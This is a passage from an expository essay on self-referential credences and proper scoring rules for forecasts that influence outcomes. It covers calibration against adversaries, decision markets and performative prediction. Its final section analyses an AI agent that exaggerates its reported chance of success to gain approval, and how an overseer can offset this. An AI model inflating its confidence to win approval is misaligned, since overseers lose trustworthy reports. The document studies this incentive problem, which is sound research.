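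Joyce and Weatherson's remedy doesn't help here. Apart from the sentence and its negation, the only propositions we can build are one that must be true and one that must be false. You can have credences of 1 and 0 in those without changing either total.

Even so, the incoherent pair describes the situation poorly. If you know that your credence in the sentence is 0.5, you know that the sentence is false, so your credence in it is too high. You also already have a credence of 1 in its negation. Your score is lower than any coherent person's, but it comes entirely from an error that you can see. Carr thinks that neither incoherent nor unstable credences are attractive in this kind of case, and that it therefore favours neither side. This is one reason she relies on the handstand instead.

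By Konek and Levinstein's standard, every credence in the sentence is irrational, because whichever one you have, you should prefer another. They accept this, and argue that choices can have the same problem. In one example, Betsy can press one of two buttons, and sensors detect which she prefers. If she strictly prefers one, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, button A pays $10 and button B pays nothing. Whatever her preferences are, she should have different ones. Konek and Levinstein attribute this to the world, not to their account of rationality.

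Pettigrew (2018), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, denies that there can be situations in which every option is irrational. For Pettigrew, being rational is doing as well as you can in your situation. If God offers you whatever whole number of units of utility you name and you say 99, someone could point out that 100 would have been better. But that criticism fails, because the same criticism would apply to 100. Joyce, by contrast, accepts that every choice here is irrational.

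Pettigrew's point seems to apply to the sentence too. If your credence in it is 0.3, someone could object that the sentence is true and that a credence of 1 would fit it better. But anyone with a credence of 1 would face a similar objection, so it may be unfair to call you irrational. This doesn't settle which credence to have. If doing as well as you can means getting the best score available to you, you should have the incoherent pair, as Caie argues. To avoid that conclusion, we need a reason to judge credences by something other than the score they would get if you had them.

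### Whether the rules of probability apply

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, draws a more general conclusion from sentences like this. He pictures the world as a network in which arrows lead from each thing to whatever depends on it, and the agent is one point in the network. Arrows lead to her from the things she observes, and from her to the things she at least partly controls, including the truth of the sentence about her own credence. There are also many things she neither observes nor controls.

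Garrabrant notes that a common argument for Bayesian credences is that any others make worse predictions in every possible world. That argument assumes that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes, so he thinks it gives her no reason to have Bayesian credences about things she controls. He suggests this may be why logical inductors, the market-based programs from the five-and-ten problem, don't seem entirely Bayesian, since they can assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities.

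Garrabrant's restriction doesn't apply to facts that are independent of anyone's beliefs, such as when the Sun will swallow the Earth, so one critic's reply that most facts about the future are of this kind doesn't count against it. Another objection is that people are often uncertain about the past, for example about how a covered coin landed. Garrabrant counts only what has affected the agent as part of her past, but admits that he can't cleanly separate what she has observed from what she hasn't.

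A more serious reply is that Bayesian credences can be defended without appealing to accuracy. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from requirements on how to extend ordinary logic to uncertain claims, and those requirements don't involve time or the effects of belief. If they are reasonable, they support having coherent credences even about things that depend on those credences. But the theorem doesn't pick out a particular credence, so it doesn't determine how confident Bob should be about his jump.

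Critics also argue that Bayesian reasoning can handle such cases if we include the agent in our model of the world. This works well for an onlooker, whose credence doesn't affect Alice's chances. An onlooker who knows that Alice has a credence of 0.2 in her promotion should have a credence of 0.8 in it. Alice can use the same model, but she has to find a credence that the model still supports once she has it. There is one such credence for Alice, infinitely many for Bob, and none for someone considering the sentence about her own credence.

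Konek and Levinstein assume that people in these cases know exactly what their credences are. Without that assumption, someone can coherently have a credence of 0.5 in the sentence and a credence of 0.5 that her credence in it is below 0.5. As Carr notes, introspection can be wrong, so this isn't absurd. But an onlooker who knows that her credence in the sentence is exactly 0.5 can be certain that the sentence is false.

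## Scoring forecasts that change or select the outcome

People who want honest forecasts often reward forecasters for accuracy. This works when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as with most weather forecasts. But Alice and Bob could affect their chances just by being confident or doubtful, and a published forecast can have a similar effect, as when a warning that a bank will fail starts a run on it. Forecasts can also affect which predictions can be scored. If a government uses forecasts to choose between two policies, nobody will find out how the rejected policy would have turned out.

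### What a proper scoring rule assumes

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster can always get her best expected score by reporting her credence, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper as long as her report can't change the chance of the event, because her report then affects the expected penalty only through her error.

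Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not influence the outcome, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956 (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Without that assumption, a false report can get a better expected score than an honest one.

### An adversary who controls the weather

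Suppose someone hears each day's forecast and then makes it rain exactly when the stated chance is below 1/2. If the forecaster says 0.3, it rains and she misses by 0.7. If she says 0.8, it stays dry and she misses by 0.8. She does best by saying 1/2, but she still misses by 1/2. Her forecast affects whether it rains in the same way that the probability you assign to the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" affects whether that sentence is true.

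One bad forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster, so critics usually look at a long record. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which she says 30%, and so on for every other figure. This adversary gives every day with the same forecast the same weather. Each figure she uses is therefore at least 1/2 away from the actual frequency of rain on the days she uses it, however long the record.

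Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making her next forecast is certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. She believes rain is exactly as likely each day as she says it is, so she expects her overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. The same is true of any infinite selection of days, provided that whoever selects them decides on each day before seeing its weather.

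The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, not what will happen, and Dawid found it troubling. Suppose that each day she announces a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and 80% of the days turn out hotter. Adding a few degrees to her later forecasts seems sensible, but if she is coherent, her latest forecast already takes this record into account, so she has to regard the record as bad luck. She must also give probability 0 to facing the rain adversary every day forever, because she would then be miscalibrated.

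Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior beliefs can guarantee that a forecaster will be well calibrated, because the real chance of rain could depend on her forecast and always differ from it. In Oakes's example, the real chance is 1/2 higher than any forecast up to 1/2, so it rains on 80% of the days for which she says 30%. For higher forecasts, the real chance is lower than the one she states. This doesn't require the weather to respond to her announcement, since her forecast can be calculated from her prior beliefs and the weather so far. Any other deterministic forecasting method has the same weakness. The philosopher Gordon Belot notes that such methods can be made to fail even a very weak test that sorts the days into just two groups, those with forecasts of at least 1/2 and those with lower ones.

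Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that the forecaster can escape by randomising. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe nature as an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation. Suppose she tosses a coin each day to decide between saying 0.49 and saying 0.51. The adversary can no longer make it rain on only the 0.49 days, so in the long run both groups will have about the same share of rainy days. She is nearly calibrated if that share is close to half, and if it is much higher or lower, she can move to other figures.

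The proof in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra 2011) treats forecasting as a game in which nature tries to make the forecaster's calibration as bad as possible. The forecaster may give only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If nature had to announce its strategy first, including any randomising, she could work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted probability, which would keep her nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, she must then also have a randomised strategy that does as well when nature announces nothing.

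Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, consider an adversary who hears today's forecast before choosing the outcome. Ordinary calibration is then impossible, but it is also needlessly strict, because it treats 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated forecasts. Foster and Hart instead pool nearby forecasts. Suppose the adversary makes it rain when the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry when the forecast is above 50%. A forecaster can meet the pooled standard by saying 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, since it will then rain on half the days for which she says roughly 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method achieves this smooth calibration against every adversary.

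| Forecasts | What nature may know when it sets today's weather | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | No limit, since the result concerns only what the forecaster expects | She is certain that she will be calibrated |
| Deterministic | Her method and the past, and so today's forecast | No method is calibrated on every sequence |
| Randomised | Her method and the past, but not today's random draw | Some method is almost certain to be nearly calibrated |
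| Deterministic, with nearby figures pooled | Everything, including today's forecast | Some method is always nearly calibrated |

A forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill. If dry and wet days alternate, the pattern is easy to learn and predict perfectly, yet a forecaster who keeps saying roughly 50% is smoothly calibrated, with a Brier penalty of about 0.25 a day. Foster and Vohra acknowledge that someone who knows nothing about meteorology can be well calibrated. They also report a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes people who know the true chances, an ignorant forecaster who randomises in the right way can nearly always pass it too. Her forecasts aren't honest either, because a coin, rather than her beliefs, determines whether she says 0.49 or 0.51.

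### Forecasts for policies that nobody tries

A forecaster can have a reason to lie even if she cannot affect how likely each policy is to work. Suppose a city is choosing between two policies, and she knows that the first has a 0.6 chance of success and the second a 0.1 chance. The city will adopt whichever policy has the higher forecast, then penalise her by the Brier score of her forecast for that policy alone.

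If she is honest, the city adopts the first policy, and she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports 0.05 for the first policy and 0.1 for the second, the city adopts the second, and she expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her forecast for the second policy is accurate, and nobody will test her forecast for the first. She looks like a better forecaster, but the city's chance of success has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. Boeken and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone predicts a terrible traffic jam on one road so that drivers take another, where traffic is easier to predict.

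Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. If the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule can be strictly proper for the whole set of forecasts. The rejected policy never produces an outcome, so the expert's payment can't depend on whether her forecast for it was right. If her payment depends on that forecast in some other way, she will report whichever figure pays the most, whatever she believes. A rule can give her a strict reason to be honest about the policy the city adopts, but for the other policy it can only remove any reason to lie.

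This matters for decision markets, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes as a set of prediction markets, one for each possible action, and a rule for choosing an action based on their forecasts. If traders know that the action with the best forecast will always be chosen, they may have reason to push down the price of another action.

### Giving every policy a chance

Yiling Chen and colleagues found a remedy, which is to adopt every policy with some positive probability and divide the score by that probability. Suppose the city adopts the policy with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The expert's expected penalty is then

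0.9 × (penalty for the favoured policy / 0.9) + 0.1 × (penalty for the other policy / 0.1).

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two Brier penalties. She can't improve her score by changing which policy the city favours, because both forecasts count in full either way.

| Forecasts for the two policies | Expected penalty if the city always adopts the favourite | Expected penalty with Chen's remedy |
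|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 |

According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), this kind of randomising, with the matching correction to the scores, is exactly what is needed to restore the incentive to be honest. The traders don't need to know the city's exact probabilities when they make their forecasts. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* notes, they only have to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

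But the city has to be willing to adopt a policy that it thinks is worse. If it does so with a 10% chance, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 instead of 0.6. It can reduce this loss by giving the worse policy a chance of only 1%, but then it has to multiply the expert's penalty by 100 whenever that policy is chosen. As with programs that explore every option, some policies are too dangerous to adopt even once. If the city would refuse to adopt one of them, the expert has no reason to give an honest forecast for it.

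Another approach is to give up on honest forecasts for the rejected policies. The city could pay the expert 1 if the policy it adopts succeeds and 0 if it fails. She then expects 0.6 if the city adopts the first policy and 0.1 if it adopts the second, so she and the city prefer the same policy. But she gets the same payment whether she reports 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.1, because the city adopts the first policy either way.

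Boeken and colleagues fix part of this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference between the policies' chances of success, so that the expert never gains by recommending the worse one. If the bonus is 0.4 × (1 − Brier penalty), she expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904 for honest forecasts. Exaggerating the first policy's chance to 0.9 would reduce this to 0.868, and getting the second policy adopted would give her at most 0.464. She will therefore be honest about the policy that the city adopts, but she can still say 0.3 instead of 0.1 for the other without penalty. The city also has to know in advance roughly how much the policies' chances of success differ.

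*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that a decision maker can make two or more forecasters compete and so get honest conditional forecasts while always taking the best action. Suppose two experts know the same things about the policies, and each expert's reward is the other's penalty minus her own. If one expert reports 0.05 for the first policy and the city adopts the second as a result, both receive the same low penalty, so she gains nothing. If the city adopts the first policy anyway, her penalty is 0.54 and her rival's is 0.24, so she loses. The paper also proves that only zero-sum competition of this kind can achieve this result. In its toy experiments, models trained to compete did not learn to influence outcomes with their predictions, even in environments that rewarded doing so.

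### Forecasts that influence what they predict

In machine learning, a performative prediction is one that influences what it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once she has made it. This is the same condition as self-consistency. In one of their examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is x, the chance of a run is

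x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

Three forecasts are honest, namely 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because each makes the last term zero. But none of them gets the best score:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A newspaper that cares only about its Brier score should announce that a run on the bank is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but announcing it makes a run so likely that the gain in predictability outweighs the error. The newspaper could have honestly forecast a 10% chance, which would have been much better for the bank.

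A dishonest forecast can score best even when there is only one honest forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.18 + 0.4x, where x is the forecast. The only honest forecast is 0.3, which has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 0 has a lower expected penalty, 0.18, although the forecaster knows that the event then has an 18% chance of happening. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at one of the extremes. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

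For events with two outcomes, some proper scoring rules bring the forecast with the highest expected score as close to an honest one as we like, provided that we know a limit on how strongly forecasts can influence the event. But such rules have to make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. An expert might earn millions of dollars for a forecast near 2/3 and only a few cents for one near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the two forecasts arbitrarily close.

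Stopping the forecaster from taking her own influence into account works better. Suppose she checks how likely the event was after each forecast and makes that her next forecast. If the chance is 0.18 + 0.4x when she forecasts x, and she starts at 0.8, her next forecasts will be 0.5, 0.38, 0.332 and so on, approaching the honest forecast of 0.3. At each step she treats the chance as given and tries only to match it, much as Konek and Levinstein think we should judge a belief by its fit rather than by what it causes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also ends up close to an honest forecast if each trader has little influence on the price.

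Honesty doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the bank example, this process leads to 0.1 if the newspaper starts below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but only one is likely to ruin the bank. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that perfectly accurate predictions usually exist but can have arbitrarily bad scores, since the outcome may remain very unpredictable.

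### When honest reports are possible

Boeken and colleagues begin with a case in which no forecast can be right. If experts forecast a high chance of many Covid-19 cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If they forecast a low chance, it does nothing and there are many. This is the same problem as the rain adversary, but the experts can avoid it by making two forecasts, one for cases with distancing and one for cases without it. Both can be correct, because the original forecast influenced the number of cases only through the government's decision. More generally, an accurate forecast always exists if forecasts are conditional on everything through which they could affect the outcome.

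That brings back the problem of the two policies, since the government will test only one of the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that without restrictions on how forecasts affect decisions, ordinary scoring rules can fail even for the tested forecast. Their most general solution is to penalize only the error, (x − p)². All of these forecasters lie under the ordinary score to reduce the unpredictability, p(1 − p), so this change would remove their reason to lie. In the bank example, the three honest forecasts would each have a penalty of 0, and announcing that a run is certain would have a penalty of about 0.003.

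Nobody can read the error off a single outcome, but it is possible to estimate it from several. If a forecast of x applies to n cases and the event happens in a share s of them, the estimate is

(s − x)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The last term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce between the forecast and the results. For example, if an expert says 0.7 about 20 similar cases and the event happens in 10 of them, the estimated error is 0.04 − 0.25/19, or about 0.027. The estimate is right on average for any n of at least 2, but the forecast must have the same influence in every case, which is hard to arrange for a bank run. It also can't reward honesty against the rain adversary, where every forecast is wrong, and it still doesn't cover policies that nobody tries.

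A more direct solution is to score the forecast against something it can't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that proper scoring works if the chances of the scored result don't depend on the report. For instance, the decision maker could commit to a decision before reading the report, or use a substitute measure constructed beforehand. Committing first protects the score by making the forecast useless for that decision.

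Sometimes a decision maker doesn't need honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an agent, such as an AI system, that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. The agent is scored for accuracy but also benefits from getting approval to act. They prove that under the approval rule that is best for the decision maker, some agents do better by exaggerating. But the decision maker can predict how much they will exaggerate and require a higher reported probability to compensate.

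Suppose a decision-maker wants to approve actions with at least a 0.5 chance of success, and the agent values approval as much as 0.09 on the Brier score. She should approve only reports of 0.8 or more. An agent with a credence of 0.6 will then report 0.8, since the lie worsens its expected score by only (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. An agent with a credence of 0.4 would lose 0.16 by reporting 0.8, so it reports 0.4 and doesn't get approval. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.5 would lose 0.09, which approval exactly offsets. She approves the right actions whatever the mix of agents, but she has to know how much they value approval compared with accuracy. If they value it at more than 0.25, even an agent with a credence below 0.5 may gain by reporting 1, and no threshold can prevent this.
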